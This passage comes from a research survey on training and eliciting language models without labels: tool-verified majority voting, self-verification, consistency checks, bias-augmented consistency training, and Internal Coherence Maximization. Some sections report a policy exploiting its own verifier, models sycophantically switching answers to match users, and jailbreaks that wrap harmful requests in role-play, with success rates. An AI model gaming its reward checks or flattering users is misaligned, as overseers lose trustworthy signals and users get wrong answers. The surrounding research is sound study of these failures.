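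The entropy bonus sometimes mattered more than the novelty bonus. In the AIME 2024 run, removing the novelty bonus lowered single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 17.1% to 15.9%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 6.6%. All three changes together also improved training with gold labels, so they seem to help exploration in general rather than specifically fix bad pseudo-labels. EVOL-RL's advantage may also depend on the starting model. When Wang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, it averaged the same as plain majority voting.

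### Checking the answers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In the Countdown arithmetic task, a player might have to make 82 from 3, 4, 6 and 25. There are up to 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers, three operations and the brackets, but checking that 25 × 4 − 6 × 3 works takes only three small calculations. He et al. name this difference in difficulty as one of two promising sources of rewards that need no labels. The other is large collections of unlabelled text.

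*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the gap to correct votes. A small language model turns each rollout's reasoning into a Python program and runs it. If the output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. In the example with four 12s and three 15s, if two of the 15s pass the check and no other rollout does, 15 wins by 11 votes to 4. Unlike the other changes to the vote, this one can favour a correct minority based on evidence about the calculation itself.

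With this check, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for plain majority voting. The method scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though some margins were well within the variation between runs. Using 16 checked rollouts also gave better results than 64 unchecked ones, with 60% fewer tokens.

The interpreter is reliable, but the language model that writes the programs gave correct verdicts only about 73% of the time. Discarding every unverified rollout worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes. A verifier with half a billion parameters could make the labels less stable than plain voting. The check is better suited to catching arithmetic errors than misreadings of the problem, because a program based on a misreading will reproduce the wrong answer.

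Some of the new information might come from the second language model rather than the tool, as it does when Gorbett and Shirazi use another model's probabilities as the reward. To test this, the researchers let the policy write its own checking programs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then lost most of its gain, with AIME accuracy of 16.7%, but Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its gain, at 39.8% compared with 40.0% with the separate verifier and 36.4% with plain voting. A more capable policy can apparently use the interpreter well without a second model.

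The benefit was largest on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

He et al. tested whether a model can check solutions without a tool. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown problems, had each model judge its own solutions, and used the judgments as rewards. Both models reached higher accuracy than when the reward was average log-probability. True performance rose throughout training, although the rewards became less accurate around step 200 before recovering and settling above 50% accuracy. The researchers attribute the dip to the policy exploiting its own verifier.

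It is doubtful that this is an external reward, as they present it. The rules of arithmetic are external, but the policy gives the verdict, and it can be wrong or learn to approve bad solutions. For Countdown, a short program could give the correct verdict every time. The rise in true performance is better evidence than reward accuracy, since just above 50% would be unimpressive for a yes-or-no judgement. Success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-trained version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

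## Rewarding consistency between separate answers

A majority vote compares several answers to one question, but answers to different questions can also contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Its probability that Argentina survives the group stage must be at least as high, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

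Researchers have used several constraints of this kind. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and the probabilities of combined events must obey the axioms of probability. Preferences should be asymmetric, so a judge that prefers essay A to essay B should still prefer A when it reads B first. They should also be transitive, so a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Irrelevant changes to a prompt, such as adding a user's guess at the answer, shouldn't change the model's answer.

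These constraints are meant to serve as a proxy for truth, because true statements never contradict each other. But false statements can also be consistent with each other. Twenty unrelated yes–no questions have more than a million sets of answers that satisfy the negation rule, and only one of those sets is entirely correct. A consistency reward can therefore lead the model to the truth only if something else already makes it favour the correct set.

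### Searching for truth with negation alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the first well-known attempt to find truth using the negation rule. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier whose input is the language model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally). CCS is not a reward, because it leaves the model unchanged and doesn't score its responses. The researchers hoped that a model that had learned to repeat people's mistakes might still represent the truth internally.

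For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS builds one text x⁺ that answers yes and another, x⁻, that answers no. The language model processes both. Their activations differ in an obvious way, because the texts end in different words, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text and does the same for the "no" texts. The probe then turns each result into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

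$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+), p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises this. The second term would also fail on its own, because the probe could assign 0 to both texts.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
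| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same loss, although one probe classifies cats as mammals and the other doesn't. CCS can separate the texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires known answers. They also describe how conjunctions could, in principle, remove that requirement. A statement that joins a true claim to a false one is false, so the group it falls into should be the false one.

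CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Only one model, UnifiedQA, was much affected by misleading prompts, which began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

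In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that CCS's loss has no special connection to truth, because a probe can minimize it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose h is 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and the probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, even though it gives "yes" a probability of 0 for "Are cats mammals?", which has three words.

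A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of each question in any set doesn't change the total. So for any other set of answers, every probe has a counterpart with the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to represent them. CCS could still work if truth were the most prominent feature in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending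 in "Shed".

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. A classifier trained with labels worked well, so the activations contained the right answer. The researchers caution that the probe may have detected only whether the word given as Alice's opinion matched the last word of the text.

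They also tried a version in which the prompt never gave Alice's view of the text being classified. Instead, it included a few examples in which Alice named each text's topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

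The negation rule may not have contributed much even to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use the rule, yet it was about 97% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from comparing a "yes" text with a "no" text.

Adding more consistency rules might rule out features that track the words "banana" and "shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would rule out a feature that tracks Alice's opinion. A language model needs to represent what people believe in order to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be logically consistent and still false. Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably has only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. This seems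 optimistic for a model trained on text from millions of people.

Later fixes have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a feature like Alice's opinion has less influence. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and a range of other methods on harder data and found that none was reliable. Given political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods classified them by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining CCS-style training with labels from easier tasks helped only partly.

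### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

The cost of inconsistent forecasts can be measured in money. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, and is willing to buy tickets at those prices: $0.70 for one that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the trader makes $0.20 whatever happens.

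Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. Their imaginary market has logarithmic payoffs, which makes errors near 0 and 1 more expensive. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

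Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, but the first pair gives a profit of 0.010 and the second gives 0.057.

The measure covers ten rules because a single rule is easy to satisfy. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes the negation test, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but fails the rule P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A), because the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25. By my count, constant forecasts of 0.5 satisfy seven of the ten rules. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. They are probably right, but a consistent model can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who treated unrelated events as independent coin tosses, and correctly calculated the probabilities of their combinations, would give bettors no guaranteed profit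 but would know nothing about the future.

Consistency correlated with accuracy to some extent. They tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended but before the test. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The table shows how strongly the guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive value means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

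| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Constant forecasts of 0.5 fail only the first three rules in the table, and on the news questions those rules had the three highest correlations of the ten. Negation, the rule behind CCS, correlated poorly there. Some of the correlation only reflects that better models tend to do better at most tasks. Error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the researchers excluded any that did worse than constant guessing.

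A very capable model can also be inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human, on positions where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases.

Correlation across existing models doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Their program asked it several related questions, calculated the consistent forecasts that a trader would use to exploit its answers, and returned those instead. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule they had corrected for, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or make them more consistent on other rules. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model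 trained on such a measure could raise its score without forecasting any better.

Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious negation errors, where the two probabilities summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2, fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%. Serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only about five of 104 questions, so it is safer to conclude that fixing negation didn't help with paraphrases.

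### Ignoring a user's opinion or a misleading wrapper

Consistency is more useful as a training target when developers know which of two prompts produces the better answer. For example, language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users whether or not the users are right. A model may answer a plain question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a different one. Developers can therefore use the model's answer to the plain question as the training target for the prompt that includes the suggestion.

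Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. They then added a remark to each question suggesting a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response to the altered prompt. This is supervised training on the model's own text, without gold labels or reinforcement learning. The suggestion was sometimes right, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing with the user.

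Before training, suggesting a wrong option made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points on types of question that weren't in the training data. Training instead on the model's own answers to plain prompts reduced it only to 16 points. The method also reduced the effect of some influences that were absent from training, such as worked examples in which a black square always marked the right option. Across eight of these, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points.

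The improvement didn't extend to every irrelevant change. When the model had to choose the better of two texts, swapping their order still changed its choice about half the time. Its answers to ten paraphrases of the same question varied slightly more than before. The side effects were small. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model's accuracy fell just as far. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests it had learned to ignore some things it should have followed.

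Chua and colleagues also checked whether the biased reasoning contradicted itself. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to biased MMLU prompts, the reasoning was coherent and led to the wrong option that the prompt favoured. The reasoning in one response was that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth because it may mean that firms are investing in newer technology. Checking for contradictions within a single response would miss such cases. Training on the comparison between prompts reduced their share to 15.1%.

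In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer Google models and compared it with a second method, which trains the model's activations for the altered prompt to resemble the original model's activations for the plain prompt. The second method applies only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The table shows, in percent, how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user and how accurately it answered unaltered MMLU questions.

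| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, output training | Avoided, activation training | MMLU, before | MMLU, output training | MMLU, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
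| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The gains were large for the four Gemma models and small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. Training on the model's own current answers also seems to matter. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% when the researchers trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They used the same approach against jailbreaks, which are texts that surround a harmful request to get the model to comply, for instance by asking it to play an amoral character. Output training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. Activation training had less effect on both. Attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time, and the model answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts. The harmless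 set has only 105 prompts, but a drop of 25 points is too large to be chance. Extra refusals are an expected side effect, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly consistent. The usual remedy is to add examples of harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, which the researchers didn't do.

The method still depends partly on human judgement, because people decide which prompt is the plain one and which additions are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues also kept only the harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when a jailbreak surrounded them. They acknowledge that without such a filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe. Likewise, if the model gets a plain question wrong, the training teaches it to keep the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests. Unlike CCS, this method has a way to choose between two consistent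 patterns of behaviour, because people have chosen which prompt's answer the model should match.

### Agreement among a model's own judgements

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several responses to a prompt and then acts as the judge that compares them. Its verdicts become preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, and the improved model repeats the process. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out that such a model contains a second, implicit judge. Preference optimisation raises the probability of preferred responses relative to a reference model, so the quantity

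$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

works as a score for response y. When they trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in the usual self-rewarding way, the two judges disagreed on about half of all pairs. Two unrelated judges would disagree about as often, so at least one of them was providing almost no information about the other's preferences.

Their method, SCIR, adds a loss that pulls the two judges' probabilities together whenever one of them is more than 70% confident. Like CCS, it needs a term that rewards confidence, because otherwise both judges could settle at 50%. The policy trains only on pairs where the judges agree. To reduce the influence of response order and instruction wording, SCIR averages the prompted judge's verdicts over both orders and two versions of the instructions.

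Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 24.9%. In this test, another language model picks the better response to everyday requests, and the win rate is adjusted for length. Ordinary self-rewarding stayed at about 10.7%, and training with a separate reward model reached 15.9%. SCIR's average response length doubled despite a length penalty in training, so a preference for longer text may still explain some of the gain, even with the test's adjustment. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed.

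The contribution of the consistency loss itself is less clear. When Zhou and colleagues removed it for the last round only, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. The process also started with labelled data. Before the first round, the model trained on 5,000 instruction examples, a second curated set of instructions, and 2,000 examples of how to judge responses.

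*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge instead of the model that it judges. For each pair of responses, the judge writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict of +1 or −1. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum is the pseudo-label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts are −1, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, their average is about +0.33, so the sum is positive and the new label is +1. Including the earlier labels makes the training labels less sensitive to sudden changes in the judge's verdicts, as the slow teacher does in Co-rewarding.

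A rollout gets +1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. A rollout that matches gets another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the others. EVOL-RL, by contrast, rewarded unusual solutions to keep the model's answers varied. A judge that always preferred the longer response and always gave the same reason would get the highest possible reward under this scheme, and would also satisfy asymmetry and transitivity.

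The trained judges seem to have avoided this. On five benchmarks with known preferences, ConsistRM raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning with gold labels reached 72.5%, and plain majority voting 71.7%. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 68.6% to 71.0%. Most of that gain came from a benchmark that counts a verdict as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, while Qwen3-8B's rose by less than three points.

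Liang and colleagues used no labels in the reward, but both models could already judge most pairs correctly, so training for agreement began from mostly correct judgments. The runs lasted four passes through the data, which is about when the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues collapsed. Longer training would be a harder test of whether the memory of earlier labels prevents collapse.

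## Choosing labels that cohere with one another

Consistency rules alone allow a huge number of wrong labellings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that a base model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assigns True or False to a few thousand unlabelled claims. Developers can then fine-tune a model on these pseudo-labels, for instance to make a reward model for reinforcement learning.

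### The score

ICM turns every task into a list of claims. One claim from TruthfulQA is that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model continues with True or False. To test a label, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. The sum of the log-probabilities is the mutual predictability of the label set D:

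$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and P_θ is the base model's probability. The full score subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D):

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight α sets how much predictability counts. Under the contradiction rules, two different answers to one question can't both be true, and preferences between responses must be asymmetric.

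Mutual predictability should be high when the labels follow a concept that the model already understands. If correct sums are marked True and incorrect ones False, a model that knows arithmetic can work out the pattern and predict the next label, whereas it can only guess at random labels. The method therefore assumes that the concept that makes the labels most predictable is the one the developers want.

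### Lying, honesty and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. That leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. The table compares three of these with the labelling that marks everything True. The probabilities are invented for illustration. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, as in the published formula.

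| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Sum of logs | I(D) | U, α = 1 | U, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.4 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.8 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.2 | −14 |

The first labelling is the sensible one. The second reverses every label, and CCS could not distinguish it from the first. ICM can, because the base model has learned what "harmless" means and assigns a higher probability to the labelling that applies the word to honesty. The third labelling mixes two standards, so its labels are poor evidence for one another.

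The last row marks every claim True, which is the easiest way to get a high score without judging the claims. A base model tends to continue patterns, so after seeing three claims marked True it will confidently mark the fourth True, whatever the claim is. This labelling scores highest on mutual predictability alone, but the contradiction penalty with α = 1 is enough to prevent it from scoring highest overall.

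Wen and colleagues, however, start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. At 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.50 to 0.52 is enough to offset a contradiction, and in this example the all-True labelling again scores highest. The penalty is therefore weak as published. They report that maximising U still left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

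### Searching for labels

Trying every labelling is impossible, since 2,000 claims have 2^2000 of them. ICM searches by simulated annealing, a method that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it doesn't get stuck, and becomes stricter over time. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that could contradict a labelled one are about 100 times more likely to be picked.
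2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
3. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. If the change Δ is positive, keep the new labels. Otherwise, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T).

Labeling another claim always adds a negative term to the score U, so a new label raises U only if it makes the existing labels easier to predict. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other labels are unaffected. With α = 50, U falls by 5.3. As the temperature T falls from 10 at the first iteration to about 1.3 at the thousandth, the chance that ICM would accept this label drops from 59% to less than 2%.

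ICM makes the repair before the comparison so that a correct new label can replace an incorrect old one. Suppose the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" marked True, and the search adds "5 + 5 = 10", also marked True. ICM compares keeping the 8 and rejecting the 10 with doing the reverse, and picks whichever fits better with the other labels. Without the repair, it would often reject the new label merely because it contradicted an old one.

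### Results close to those of gold labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. The model judges whether a worked solution is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true (TruthfulQA) and which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the rest, and labelled about 2,000 to 2,600 claims for each of the first three tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

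| Task | Untrained | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Author's gender | about 65 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (gold) |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth. Wen and colleagues thought these results were too good to be true, so they copied the data into a file without labels and ran the algorithm again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on another model.

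On Alpaca, each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. One person's choices are noisy, so ICM may have won by being more consistent than a single annotator, though it still had to agree with what most people preferred. On the gender task, five hired annotators reached only 60%, and Wen and colleagues present the result as drawing out an ability that people lack.

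Models prompted with ICM's labels did clearly better than models prompted with gold labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's mistakes must therefore harm performance less than random ones, probably because they fit the model's existing concept of the task. That helps on a benchmark, but it also means that training on ICM's labels reinforces the model's misunderstandings.

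Wen and colleagues also removed the consistency rules. Accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. They still credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success, and see the consistency rules mainly as protection against this kind of failure.

ICM fails when the wanted concept isn't salient, meaning that the model wouldn't pick it out unprompted. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than chance, because the sun plays no part in how the model judges poems. ICM could miss a developer's unusual safety rule in the same way.

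### An assistant trained on the model's own labels

The original search needs every labelled claim to fit into one prompt. For training data with responses thousands of tokens long, Wen and colleagues wrote a second version that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labels all the data. The program then divides the data into several parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, the program keeps the most confident one and changes the others to be consistent with it. Once every part has new labels, the program can repeat the process.

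The researchers used this method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot. The task description was "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to supply the rewards for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and following instructions. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

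The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. The judge was the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the scores measure how well the responses meet a standard that Anthropic already uses. No people compared the responses, and for mathematics and code a reward model's score is weaker evidence than checking the answers. The two reward models and the judge were all Claude models, so they may share preferences that people don't have.

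The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79%, less than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On the two hardest subsets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The ICM reward model did beat one trained on only 512 human labels, by 6%.

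In the June 2025 first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the experiment used smaller Claude models. The reward model trained without human labels scored higher, 75.0% against 72.2%, and its assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, again judged by a production reward model. If ICM draws out what a model knows, its advantage should grow as models improve, yet it disappeared with the stronger one. Wen and colleagues suspect that the production labels were especially good for mathematics and code. Alternatively, a stronger model may learn more from good labels. The two experiments also differ in their data and algorithm, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

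People still wrote the task description and chose the response pairs. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen and colleagues concede that the algorithm gives limited control over the trained model's behavior, and that someone must still specify the task or write a constitution. They also want people to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended.

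### Simpler methods and a failed rerun

ICM is one of several methods that label a whole set of examples together. EPFL's *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* describes another, called joint inference, which often performs as well as supervised methods. Such results raise the question of how hard the tasks were.

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They measured the gap in performance between the untrained model and the same model prompted with many gold-labelled examples, then scored each method by the share of that gap it closed. If the untrained model scores 50% and gold examples raise it to 70%, a method that reaches 60% has closed half the gap.

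The simplest baseline puts a couple of randomly labelled claims in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of gold examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the benefit must come from showing the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with. On GSM8K, performance levelled off at about 61% with random labels but kept improving with gold labels, up to about 68%.

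A second baseline, bootstrapping, uses the model's own predictions as examples. The model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of these labeled claims become examples in the next prompt, and predictions from that round become examples for the following round. When the researchers also enforced consistency between rounds, by marking the model's most confident answer to each question True and any conflicting answers False, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning with this method recovered 91% to 99%.

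None of these baselines searches for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping favours them indirectly because the model chooses each label based on earlier ones. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. Both they and Wen and colleagues find that labels chosen based on other labels work well, so their results conflict less than they seem to. But the compute-intensive search seems unnecessary for these tasks.

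The method takes a lot of computation because each iteration must recompute the probability of every label already in the set. Labelling n claims therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes through the model, or about 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end processors, labelling 256 claims took hours, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The fine-tuning version used for Claude avoids this quadratic growth.

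Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. They ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the program had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task, it reached 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires gold labels. The cause is still unclear, and the earlier reproduction by one of Wen's co-authors supports the original results.

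Several of the baselines in the original paper were also too low. The prompts ended in a space, which Llama models rarely see before a word. After "The capital of France is" and a space, the model continued with a figure in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had random ones. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model and about 78% with gold examples. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the untrained model. The model therefore did much better than the human annotators before any elicitation, which left little for ICM to improve.

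The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because its consistency rule uses the gold labels and the method is supposed to work without them. Any two answers to a question must get the same label if their gold labels match and different labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all listed as wrong answers. A model that knows only that Rome is a capital can reject Rome, and the rule then forces it to reject the other three. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their own TruthfulQA figures may have the same flaw.

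They also trained on much larger sets, with about 30,000 examples from GSM8K and Alpaca. Training with gold labels gained about 10 points from the extra data. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. This is probably because a large set of gold labels adds new information, while pseudo-labels can only bring out abilities the model already has. They did not run ICM on sets this large.

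### Three kinds of harder data

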